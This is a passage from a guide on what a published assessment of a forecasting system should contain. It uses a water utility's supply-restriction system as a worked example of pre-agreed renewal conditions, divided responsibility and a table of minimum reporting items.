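An assessment is most useful when people have agreed beforehand how to respond to bad results. The water utility could renew its supplier's contract each year on two conditions: every household receives the minimum supply every day, and the system saves at least 50 million litres a year compared with districts that do not use it. The utility would lift the restrictions at once if the first condition failed, and reconsider the contract if the second did. Publishing the conditions in advance makes it harder to explain away bad results.

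The two conditions should stay separate, so that a large saving cannot make up for a household without water.

Someone also has to be responsible for each harm. The supplier could answer for errors in the forecasts, the utility for its restriction rules, and a regulator for complaints that the utility fails to resolve. Without this division of responsibility, the supplier and the utility can blame each other, and the household has nobody to complain to.

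### The minimum to demand of a published assessment

A reader should expect at least the following, whoever wrote the assessment:

| What to publish | Example for the water utility |
|---|---|
| The system, place and period, with the names of the assessors and funders | The forecasting system in one city during its first year; independent assessors, paid by the utility |
| The baseline | The same city with its new pipes and old drought rules, but without the system |
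| All 17 goals, with a reason for each one left out | Goal 15: no effect, because there was no building work |
| Benefits and harms in their own units, with the people affected | 80 million litres saved a year; 100 poor households without water for three hours a day in dry months; 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year |
| The evidence, and what nobody knows | Meter readings and household visits; illness among the households not yet known |
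| The rule for conflicts between goals | No household may fall below the minimum supply, however much water the system saves |
| The decision, who is responsible and the date of the next check | Renewed for one year; the utility's director of operations; household visits before the next dry season |

If the assessment includes a combined score, it should give the weights, the minimum and maximum of each scale, and the changes that would alter the ranking. Risks that the goals cover poorly, such as accidents and invasions of privacy, need their own entry.

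A small clinic may not manage all of this, but it can still report the baseline, the main benefit, the worst known harm and the date of the next check in half a page.
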